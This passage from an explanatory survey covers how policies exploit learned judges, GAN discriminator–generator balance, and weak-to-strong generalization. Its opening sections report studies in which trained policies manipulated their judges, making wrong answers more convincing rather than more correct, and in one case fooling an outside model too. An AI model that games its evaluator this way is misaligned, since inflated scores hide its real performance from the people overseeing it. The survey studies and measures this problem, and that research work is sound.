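| Reasoning, 8 billion, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose, through manipulation |

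The judge with the highest agreement led to a collapse, and one of the two successful judges had the lowest agreement of all.

The table also resolves part of the conflict, because both studies found that reasoning judges gave disappointing results when trained only by reinforcement learning on whether their verdicts were right. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges this way. When Liu and colleagues did the same, their reasoning judges failed much as the answer-only ones had. The judges whose policies kept high gold scores had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, a stage that Raychev and colleagues left out of their main experiment.

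The two studies disagree about answer-only judges, which held up fairly well in one and collapsed in the other. Training length may explain some of the difference, since Raychev and colleagues' main runs stopped at about 460 steps. The tasks and update methods also differed. Scoring single responses instead of comparing pairs is probably not the cause, because Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with pairwise judges and saw the same pattern.

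The gold judges also differed between the studies, and in each study the most successful judges were the ones most like the gold judge. Answer-only judges did best in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the gold judge was also answer-only, while Liu and colleagues used a reasoning gold judge and found that judges trained to copy its reasoning did best. A policy that finds a weakness in its judge will also score well with the gold judge if both have the same weakness. The similarity between judges cannot be the whole explanation, because the Llama policies' manipulation also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

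Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote about 43, 200 or 982 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before giving a score. They found that policies generally scored higher with the gold judge when their training judge reasoned for longer. But the policies with the highest gold scores had reached them by manipulation, so the extra reasoning did not make the judge safer to optimize against.

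### More convincing without being more correct

In mathematics, an answer key can replace the gold judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on grade-school problems, with each model judging its own answers without seeing the key. Zhou also limited how long the policies could reason, so that training would have many wrong answers to work on. Two rounds of training a 4-billion-parameter model raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

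The wrong answers had become more convincing. In a smaller sample, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not from the training method.

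Zhou's bound on the gap between acceptance and accuracy takes only a few steps. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting the accuracy a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − ar.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, the policy's error rate, because f is at most 1 and ar is never negative. With a = 0.20, f = 0.91 and r = 0.03, the gap is about 0.72, which is close to the 0.735 that Zhou measured and not far below the maximum of 0.80.

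The bound follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any judge. The experiments show how close training gets to it. When Zhou let the same model reason at length, it was 84% accurate, so the bound was 0.16, but the gap reached only 0.09. On a factual test where the model was 89% accurate, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

A larger policy therefore leaves less room for inflated scores as long as the task stays the same, but developers tend to switch to harder tasks, where the error rate is high again. The largest possible gap between the judge's scores and the policy's actual accuracy can also grow during training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on similar problems against a weak judge. The policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, which raised the largest possible gap from 0.67 to 0.98.

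Larger judges did not solve the problem in Zhou's experiments. A 14-billion-parameter model accepted 57% of the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers before the policy was trained and 77% afterwards, although the larger model was not used in the training. Requiring three judges from different model families to accept an answer did not help much either. When Zhou trained a policy against all three, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

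Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%. Telling the judge to solve the problem independently, without requiring a written answer, had left the share at 72%. A judge committed to its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptances cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems.

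Committing to an answer first protects a judge only if the judge can solve the task. On programming problems, it made an 8-billion-parameter judge harder to fool but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly easier to fool. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out stories and essays. If the policy has moved on to problems that its judge cannot solve, developers need to help the judge in some other way, such as by adding an opponent, as Kenton and colleagues do.

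### Does a larger policy go wrong sooner?

Raychev and colleagues compared policies of four sizes under the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy, the largest, peaked near step 130, and the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320. The two smallest policies peaked close to the end of their runs. The largest policy still had the highest peak of the four, so its extra ability was useful at first.

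This pattern disappeared with an answer-only judge of the same size. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 420 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at step 450. Since the runs ended at about step 460, either policy might have peaked later if training had continued.

Wang tested whether a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy, using 12 judge-policy pairings on grade-school mathematics, with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one comparison, Wang paired the smaller policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead, but its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

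Across the pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up being fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less, but size did not predict this across families. Wang measured the share of the possible increase in false acceptances that each policy had reached late in training. For judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this share was 37% with Qwen2.5, 67% with Llama and 85% with OLMo-2.

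Twelve pairings were too few to statistically separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of its lead over the policy. Only one of the judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies that are far ahead of their judges. Policy size had mixed effects. The larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge sooner at one threshold, but not clearly so at a lower one, and it took longer to fool the 3-billion-parameter judge.

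In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that policy size did not affect the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. Their reward models gave a score without reasoning, so the answer-only judges are the closest match, and the larger policy did not peak early under those judges either. It peaked early only under the reasoning judge. Raychev and colleagues' surviving KL records are too heavily processed to show whether this happened simply because the larger policy moved away from its starting point faster.

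The exception comes from one run per policy size, so it is weak evidence for a general law. It would still matter to a developer who used a small policy to decide how long to train a large one. A developer who stopped the 8-billion-parameter policy at the 4-billion-parameter policy's best point would have trained it about 190 steps past its own peak.

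## Generative adversarial networks: when the discriminator or the generator gets ahead

The reward models and judges described so far stayed frozen while the policy trained, so only the policy could improve. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), both components learn, and either can outpace the other. The generator, which corresponds to the policy, turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Researchers have been trying to keep the two balanced since 2014, which makes GANs the oldest well-studied case of this problem.

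### The game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The discriminator gives each image x a probability D(x) that it is real, and both networks train on one objective:

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images.

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. In each round, the training program draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and updates the discriminator to separate them better. It then draws new generated images and updates the generator so that the discriminator rates them as more likely to be real. The method allows several discriminator steps per generator step, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one because it required the least computation.

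The training program calculates how the discriminator's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and uses this to work out how to adjust the generator's weights. The generator can therefore learn only where the discriminator's output has a slope. A language-model policy, by contrast, usually gets only a score for each answer.

Suppose an image x has probability p_data(x) among real images and p_g(x) among generated ones. Its contribution to V is p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

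D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

An image that is three times as common among real images as among generated ones should get 0.75. Putting this discriminator back into the objective gives

V = 2 × JSD − log 4.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two distributions is the mean of the KL divergences from each distribution to their average. It is zero when the distributions are identical and log 2 (about 0.69) when they do not overlap.

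With an optimal discriminator, the generator minimizes V by reproducing the real distribution exactly, and D is then 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training gets there if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates adjust the generator's probabilities directly. Real training adjusts the weights of a network instead, and there a very strong discriminator turned out to be a problem, even though the proof, taken at face value, implies that the discriminator should be as strong as possible.

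### When the discriminator gets ahead

Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The probability it assigns to an image being real is D = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s is its raw score. If the generator is trained to lower log(1 − D), the slope with respect to s is −D. An image with D = 0.001 then produces a slope of only 0.001 in size, so the generator learns least from its worst images. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead, which has a slope of 1 − D, or 0.999 for the same image.

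Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that the problem has a more basic cause in the geometry of the images. A generator that turns 64 random numbers into an image with thousands of pixels can reach only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Real images probably also occupy a thin sheet. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any stretch, just as two random curves in a room almost never share a segment. There is therefore a perfect discriminator that outputs 1 on one sheet and 0 on the other and is flat almost everywhere on both.

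They also bounded the gradient that reaches the generator under the original objective. If the discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, in value and slope combined, the gradient is smaller than

M × ε / (1 − ε),

where M limits how strongly the images respond to the generator's weights. Bringing the discriminator ten times closer to perfection makes this limit about ten times smaller.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained a standard image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator at each point, and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, even against the 25-pass generator, whose images looked good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps. After 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as a factor of 100,000.

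Under the log D objective, the gradient becomes unreliable rather than vanishing. If the discriminator is perfect except for small random errors, the update amounts to one random error divided by another. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that this ratio has infinite variance if the errors in the discriminator's value and slope are independent. They admit that this assumption is too strong, but in their experiments the gradients did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the images worse.

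### The Wasserstein remedy

The objective, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can stay the same even as the generator's output gets much closer to the real data. Suppose the real data is a single point at 0 and the generator outputs a single point at θ. If θ is not 0, the average of the two distributions puts half its weight on each point. The KL divergence from each distribution to the average is then log(1 / 0.5) = log 2, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two, is also log 2. It is therefore the same at θ = 10 as at θ = 0.001, and it drops to zero only at θ = 0.

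The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is |θ|, which falls steadily as the generator approaches the data. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gave this example with two parallel lines instead of two points, and based a training method on this distance.

In this method, the discriminator returns a number f(x) that can take any value, instead of a probability. It learns to maximize the average of f on real data minus the average on generated data, while f can never be steeper than 1. In the example with θ above 0, the largest possible difference is θ, and f(x) = −x achieves it. The generator moves in the direction that increases f, which is towards 0.

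More training cannot make this discriminator's function flat between the two points, because a flat function would score worse, and it cannot make the slope steeper than 1. Training the discriminator close to its optimum therefore does no harm and gives the generator a more accurate direction. An ordinary discriminator, by contrast, can reach its optimum with a function that is flat around both points.

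Arjovsky and colleagues trained GANs with a Wasserstein loss on photographs of bedrooms, giving the discriminator five steps for every generator step. They tried three generator designs, two of which were known to do very badly in ordinary GANs, and all three produced usable samples. The Wasserstein loss fell as the images improved, while the ordinary GAN's estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence often stayed flat or rose.

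The weak point was how the researchers limited steepness. They clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, a method they called "clearly terrible". Training also became unstable at times with high learning rates or with optimizers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Even so, the results suggest that a strong discriminator harms training mainly when its output goes flat. Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed preventing that in another way, by adding random noise to both real and generated images so that the two distributions overlap.

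### When the generator gets ahead

Suppose real photographs are half cats and half dogs, and the current discriminator gives a score of 0.52 to one cat picture and about 0.50 to everything else. If the generator keeps training while the discriminator stays fixed, it scores highest by producing that one picture every time. This is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

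When the discriminator catches up, it learns that this cat is far more common among generated images than among real ones, and it rates the picture lower. The generator may then collapse onto a different picture. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training the discriminator to its optimum at every step makes such a collapse impossible, because collapsing is the generator's best strategy only against a fixed discriminator. They saw no mode collapse in any of their Wasserstein experiments.

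A policy trained against a frozen reward model is in the same position as this generator, except that its evaluator never catches up. One of Raychev and colleagues' story-writing policies similarly lost variety, opening nearly every story with the same line.

Missing variety does not prove that the generator was ahead, however. Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what the log D objective minimizes when the discriminator is optimal:

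KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 × JSD.

The KL term only lightly penalizes a generator for omitting kinds of images. If the data are half cats and half dogs, a generator that draws only cats, in their full variety, has a KL term of log 2, or about 0.69. One that draws both in their full variety but produces an impossible image 1% of the time has an infinite KL term. The objective therefore favours realism over variety even when the discriminator has fully kept up.

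### Equal pace is not enough

Training the two networks at the same speed can also fail. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this with a GAN of only two parameters.

The real data is again a point at 0 and the generator outputs a point at θ. The discriminator is a straight line, D(x) = ψx, so ψ is its slope. In the simplest version of the objective, the discriminator tries to lower ψθ and the generator tries to raise it. With a step size of h, updating both at once gives

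new θ = θ + hψ

new ψ = ψ − hθ.

The solution is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score. Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + h², so the parameters move away from the solution for any step size h.

Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with h = 0.1, the generator reaches the data at 0 after about 16 steps. By then the discriminator's slope is about −1.08, close to its steepest, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the generator overshoots again from the left. After 100 steps the pair is 64% further from the solution than at the start.

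With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant and the pair circles the solution forever. Updating the two in turn instead of together also leads to stable cycles. Giving the discriminator five steps per turn doesn't help, because in Mescheder and colleagues' formula extra steps act like a larger step size, which changes the speed of the cycling without bringing the pair closer to the solution.

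The Wasserstein version also fails on this example if the discriminator gets a fixed number of steps. The discriminator's steepness is capped at 1, so its best slope jumps from −1 to 1 as θ crosses 0, and a fixed number of small steps cannot make that jump. Arjovsky and colleagues' argument requires a discriminator that is always close to its optimum, which five steps do not guarantee.

What does work is a gradient penalty, which charges the discriminator for being steep. In this example, it subtracts (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective, so the second update becomes

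new ψ = ψ − h(θ + γψ).

With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, the pair spirals inward, and after 100 steps its distance from the solution is less than 1% of the starting distance. At γ = 2, the circling disappears and the pair settles fastest. Stronger penalties slow it down. At γ = 10, the slowest part of the error shrinks at about a tenth of the rate it does at γ = 2, because the discriminator is too flat to move the generator quickly.

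Without a gradient penalty, nothing rewards the discriminator for becoming flat once the generator has matched the data. For full-sized networks, the penalty is the average squared slope of the discriminator with respect to the image, measured on real images (R1) or generated ones (R2). Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either version converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. With R1, they stably trained generators for faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and for all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without a penalty, training on these tasks soon ended in mode collapse.

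### Letting the discriminator learn faster

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gives the generator and discriminator separate learning rates. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator has time to settle after each change, so the generator always learns from a nearly up-to-date discriminator. Heusel and colleagues proved that such training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither network can improve its own objective through small changes to its own parameters alone.

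The proof needs several conditions:

- The gradients must change smoothly with the weights, which rules out networks with ReLU units, a very common building block with a sharp corner in its response.
- Both learning rates must shrink towards zero, and the generator's must shrink faster. Rates of 1/n for the generator and 1/n^0.75 for the discriminator would qualify. The generator would then learn at a tenth of the discriminator's rate at step 10,000 and a hundredth at step 100 million.
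- For any fixed generator, the discriminator must settle at a local optimum that moves smoothly as the generator changes. The generator must in turn settle when it faces that discriminator.
- The random errors in the gradients must have limited variance, and the weights must stay bounded.

The two-parameter example breaks the third condition. Unless θ is 0, a steeper line always separates the two points better, so there is no best discriminator. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates did not help in this example. With infinitely small steps, different rates only stretch the circle into an ellipse.

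The rule helped in practice. Heusel and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which they introduced in the same paper. FID compares the statistics of an image classifier's activations on real and generated images, and lower is better. On a dataset of celebrity faces, separate learning rates improved the best FID of a standard GAN from 21.4 to 12.5. On bedroom images, they improved that of a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty from 20.5 to 9.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the standard GAN improved only from 37.7 to 36.9.

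In the run on faces, however, the generator's learning rate was 50 times the discriminator's. Heusel and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their theory, because the theory concerns how much each network's changes disturb the other, which the learning rates don't directly determine. But this means one can't tell from the learning rates which network is moving faster. The researchers still had to search for workable rates in every experiment.

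Other methods control the pace more directly. *FAIL* (2026), which uses adversarial training to fine-tune image generators, freezes the generator for the first steps so that the discriminator can learn to give a meaningful signal. *UCD* (2025) mentions earlier work that adjusted the discriminator's capacity during training.

### Stable training since 2025

By the 2020s, leading GANs relied on many tricks that nobody fully understood. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) replaced these tricks with a better objective in a model called R3GAN. The objective combines gradient penalties with a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one. An ordinary discriminator can separate real images from fake ones with a single boundary, so the generator only has to move its images just past that boundary at the easiest point. Comparing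 images in pairs keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator has to cover them all.

The researchers tested each part on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image:

| Loss | Penalty | Kinds of image covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | R1 only | Training diverged |
| Relativistic | R1 only | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

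Training with R1 alone failed even though Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic loss with either penalty converges near the solution. Training starts far from the solution, where the proof does not apply. A powerful discriminator can stay flat around the real images, as R1 requires, and still become extremely steep around generated ones. Stable training does not ensure variety either, since the GAN in the third row trained stably but missed almost a third of the kinds of image.

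R3GAN, which omits StyleGAN2's tricks, reached an FID of 2.75 on 256 × 256 faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on large ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) studied scaling with a similar loss in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*. Enlarging both networks without changing the settings often made training diverge, because a wider network's output changes more with each step at the same learning rate. They halved the learning rate for each doubling of width and successfully trained models of four sizes. The largest reached an FID of 2.18 on 256 × 256 ImageNet images.

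The same team's next system dropped that rule. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) kept the discriminator at 96 million parameters and trained generators of 133, 261 and 960 million parameters against it, all at the same learning rate. The largest generator, ten times the size of its discriminator, reached an FID of 1.56.

Their generators produce an image in stages, and the discriminator assesses the output of each stage separately. In earlier systems this could lead different stages to produce different pictures, so the team added a penalty for intermediate outputs that differed from the final one. The result shows that a discriminator can train a much larger generator, but because both networks kept updating throughout, it does not show that a generator can safely learn much faster than its discriminator.

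### How far the analogy to reward models goes

A generator is a good analogy for a language-model policy because both can exploit an evaluator that has stopped learning. GAN developers address this by updating the discriminator about once per generator step. RLHF usually freezes the reward model, which prevents the two models from endlessly adjusting to each other but leaves all of the reward model's weaknesses in place throughout training.

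The vanishing-gradient problem carries over less directly to language models. Most language-model training uses the evaluator's scores rather than its gradients, so a very confident evaluator can still provide a useful training signal as long as it scores some answers higher than others. In *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a model's ability to spot generated text outpaced its ability to write, but standardizing the scores within each batch kept the updates useful. The closer equivalent of a discriminator with vanishing gradients is a judge that gives every answer in a group the same score.

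The two kinds of evaluator also serve different purposes. GAN training has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer tell generated images from real ones, and the discriminator cannot reward an image for being better than the real data. Developers want a reward model to keep separating good answers from bad ones however good the policy becomes, even when the answers are better than any in its training data.

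The largest difference is in the supply of labels. The training program can label the discriminator's images automatically, because it knows which came from the dataset and which from the generator. At each step, the discriminator receives a new batch of real images alongside the generator's latest images. The discriminator paired with the 960-million-parameter generator was trained on about 77 million real images over 60 passes through ImageNet, all with correct labels. Gao and colleagues' reward models were trained on at most 100,000 comparisons.

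The supply of real images is also limited. Those 77 million were about 1.3 million different pictures, each repeated 60 times, and a discriminator can start to memorize them. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would lead to overfitting. The generated images, however, are new at every step, and they show the discriminator how the generator has changed. To give a reward model the same kind of information, someone has to keep judging the policy's new answers as the policy changes.

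## Strong students trained on a weak supervisor's labels

If a policy improves enough, whoever judges its new answers will be judging work better than their own, and some of the judgements will be wrong. A strong model can still learn from labels that are sometimes wrong. In weak-to-strong generalization, developers fine-tune a strong pretrained model, called the student, on labels from a weaker supervisor, and the student ends up more accurate than the supervisor. The supervisor labels a fixed set of examples and never scores what the student writes, so the student has no reward to exploit, but it can copy the supervisor's mistakes.

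### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models as stand-ins for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to measure how well it could perform with accurate supervision. All were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

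There were three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, which the researchers turned into two-way choices. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the share of the performance gap they recovered varied a great deal:

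| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student, same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Fell |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed low |

The worst results were on reward modeling, the task closest to real alignment training, since RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

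An auxiliary confidence loss improved the language results. This extra training term strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with the extra term. On reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the responses, without preference labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. In chess, passing labels up through models of intermediate size worked better than training the largest student directly on the smallest supervisor's labels. No method worked well on all three tasks.

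These results are now mostly of historical interest, and the confidence loss has not become a general remedy. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), models with 3 billion parameters supervised students with 7 and 8 billion parameters on following instructions. Training with the confidence loss lowered one student's average benchmark score from 35.2 to 25.3 and the other's from 26.5 to 16.0. These students had already learned to follow instructions, and they trained on the weak model's written answers instead of on two-way choices, so imitating it could harm them more.

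### Why a student can beat its teacher

Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although training pushed all of them to match the supervisors' labels. The correct rule seems to be easier for a pretrained model to learn than another model's errors.

The labels may also bring out knowledge that the student already has. To test this, the researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original strong model. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, close to the 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations.

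Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the idea about errors into a theorem. It uses squared error, which is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. They call the squared error between the trained student and its supervisor the misfit, and they proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

For example, suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the correct outputs are the same as the inputs. The supervisor's labels are 1, −1 and 3, which are off by 2, −1 and 2, for a mean squared error of (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3. The student can only fit straight lines. The line that best fits the labels is 1 + x, which gives 0, 1 and 2. It misses the labels by −1, 2 and −1, a misfit of (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. It misses the correct outputs by 1 each time, for a mean squared error of 1. The student's error is therefore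 2 lower than the supervisor's, which equals the misfit.

The supervisor's errors combined a constant upward shift of 1 with a zigzag of 1, −2 and 1. A straight line cannot follow the zigzag, so the student dropped it but copied the shift in full. If the student could also draw parabolas, it would pass through all three labels, so the misfit would be zero and the student's error would be 3, the same as the supervisor's.

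The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The best-fitting line is the point in the student's set of functions that lies closest to the labels, and the path from the labels to that point meets the set at a right angle. This requires three assumptions:

- The student's set of functions is convex, meaning that an average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Straight lines qualify, as does a network in which only the last linear layer is trained.
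- The set contains the correct function.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version with extra error terms for students that can only approximate the correct function and see a limited number of examples. The assumption that the student fits the labels as closely as possible is important, because a student that answers at random also disagrees with its supervisor a great deal but learns nothing. Disagreement counts as a gain only if it remains after this fitting.

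### Classification and real networks

Language models usually train on probabilities instead of squared errors, and their sets of functions are rarely convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, dealt with the first problem by extending the result to Bregman divergences. Given a curve φ that bends upwards, the Bregman divergence from x to y is the height of φ at x above the tangent drawn at y:

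D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y).

With φ(x) = x², this becomes (x − y)², the squared error. Another choice of φ gives the KL divergence, which covers ordinary classification. The result still required either a convex set or a mixture of several strong models, and the mixture adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the convexity assumption and the assumption that the student can represent the correct function. They average over the randomness in training both models, and their bound is

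student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε,

where all the terms are averages. The extra term ε is a product of two distances. One is between the student and the truth, and the other is between the student and what they call its posterior mean teacher, which is the average of all the supervisors that could have produced this student.

In the straight-line example, suppose that retraining the supervisor reverses its zigzag half the time, so that the labels are −1, 3 and 1 instead of 1, −1 and 3. The student fits the line 1 + x to either set. The two sets average to 0, 1 and 2, which lie on that line, so ε is zero. The student removes the error that varies between supervisors but keeps the constant shift, because every supervisor makes that mistake.

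For a simple regression model, Xu and colleagues proved that ε vanishes as the student gets larger while the misfit stays above zero, so a large enough student is certain to beat its supervisor on average. Earlier versions of the theorem assumed a capable student but did not show how its size contributed. The analysis also favours students that make confident predictions, which may help explain why the confidence loss worked on the language tasks. For real networks, researchers usually cannot compute the posterior mean teacher, so they cannot use the bound to certify in advance that a particular student will improve.

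### When more labels undo the gain

A flexible enough student, given unlimited weak labels, should eventually learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in reward modelling. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, and about 15 percentage points more on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels. The curve resembles overoptimization against a frozen reward model, with the weak labels as the proxy.

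*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses how a strong image classifier can outperform the weak model that labelled its training data. Suppose a dog's face is easy to recognize and its tail is hard. The weak model learns only faces, and it guesses when a picture shows only a tail. But it correctly labels pictures that show both, and the strong model can learn about tails from those. With plenty of data, the strong model reaches almost zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the weak model's labels. If training continues until the strong model fits every label, its test error rises to nearly the weak model's level.

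The number of examples can have the same effect even when training always runs to completion. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) studies a supervisor and a student that are equally capable. Both are linear models that learn the smallest weights that fit their data exactly. The supervisor learns from correct labels with noise added, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on new inputs.

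With 1,000 weights and 1,000 different examples, such a student can solve for the supervisor's weights exactly, so it copies every error. With 300 examples, many sets of weights fit, and the student takes the smallest. This discards part of what the supervisor learned, and the student does better than the supervisor if the discarded part contains more noise than signal. With too few examples, it loses too much of the signal. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated how many examples the student needs to do better. Depending on the noise and the structure of the inputs, the numbers that work can form a single interval, include every number below the number of weights, or form two separate intervals.

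They then gave the student more features than its supervisor. Whichever is scarcer, examples or features, becomes the bottleneck that filters out the supervisor's errors. If examples are scarcer, the student improves on its supervisor only when the number of examples is within a limited range. If features are scarcer, the student needs to be wider than a certain threshold, and more examples then help instead of hurting. A developer who enlarges the student and the dataset together may therefore move from one case to the other.

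The exact thresholds are specific to linear models, but the pattern may be more general. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to distillation experiments in which student language models' gains over their teachers shrank as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

### Does a wider gap help or hurt?

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* also varied the sizes of the weak model and the student. Its method reduces noise in the training data by comparing the weak model before and after preference training. The weak model generates answers using words that preference training made more likely, and the student trains on these answers. This method raised the scores of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students from 35.2 to 52.7 and from 26.5 to 41.6.

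Students improved more when their supervisors were closer to them in size. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter student taught by a 3-billion-parameter model also gained more than a 3-billion-parameter student taught by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the supervisors differed too, so the student's size may not explain the whole difference. The paper measured gains in points, whereas Burns and colleagues measured the share of the gap recovered. A student can gain fewer points from a weak supervisor and still recover a larger share.

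Developers can also train a strong student on the difference between two weaker models, instead of having it imitate one. In July 2026 Yu, Xu and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter student in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*. At each step of an answer, the student's target is its own original probability for each possible next token, multiplied by the ratio of the better weak model's probability to the worse one's, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the better model is twice as likely as the worse one to write a token, that token's weight doubles before rescaling. A further setting strengthens or weakens the ratio's effect. Weaknesses that the two weak models share cancel out in the ratio.

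The weak model with 4 billion parameters averaged 14.9% on four mathematics competitions, and the one with 0.6 billion averaged 1.7%. The student improved from 17.0% to 23.0%, although it started out better than both. On programming it gained only 1.2 points. In another experiment, the better weak model had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and scored 48.8%. A student that imitated it directly reached 46.5%, while one trained on the difference between the weak model's versions before and after reinforcement learning reached 51.8%.

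### A supervisor's accuracy is not its value

If a student drops some of its supervisor's errors and keeps others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. In the straight-line example, a second supervisor whose labels were all 1.5 too high would have a squared error of 2.25, lower than the first supervisor's 3. But the student can copy the whole shift, so the student's error would also be 2.25, compared with 1 when it learned from the first supervisor.

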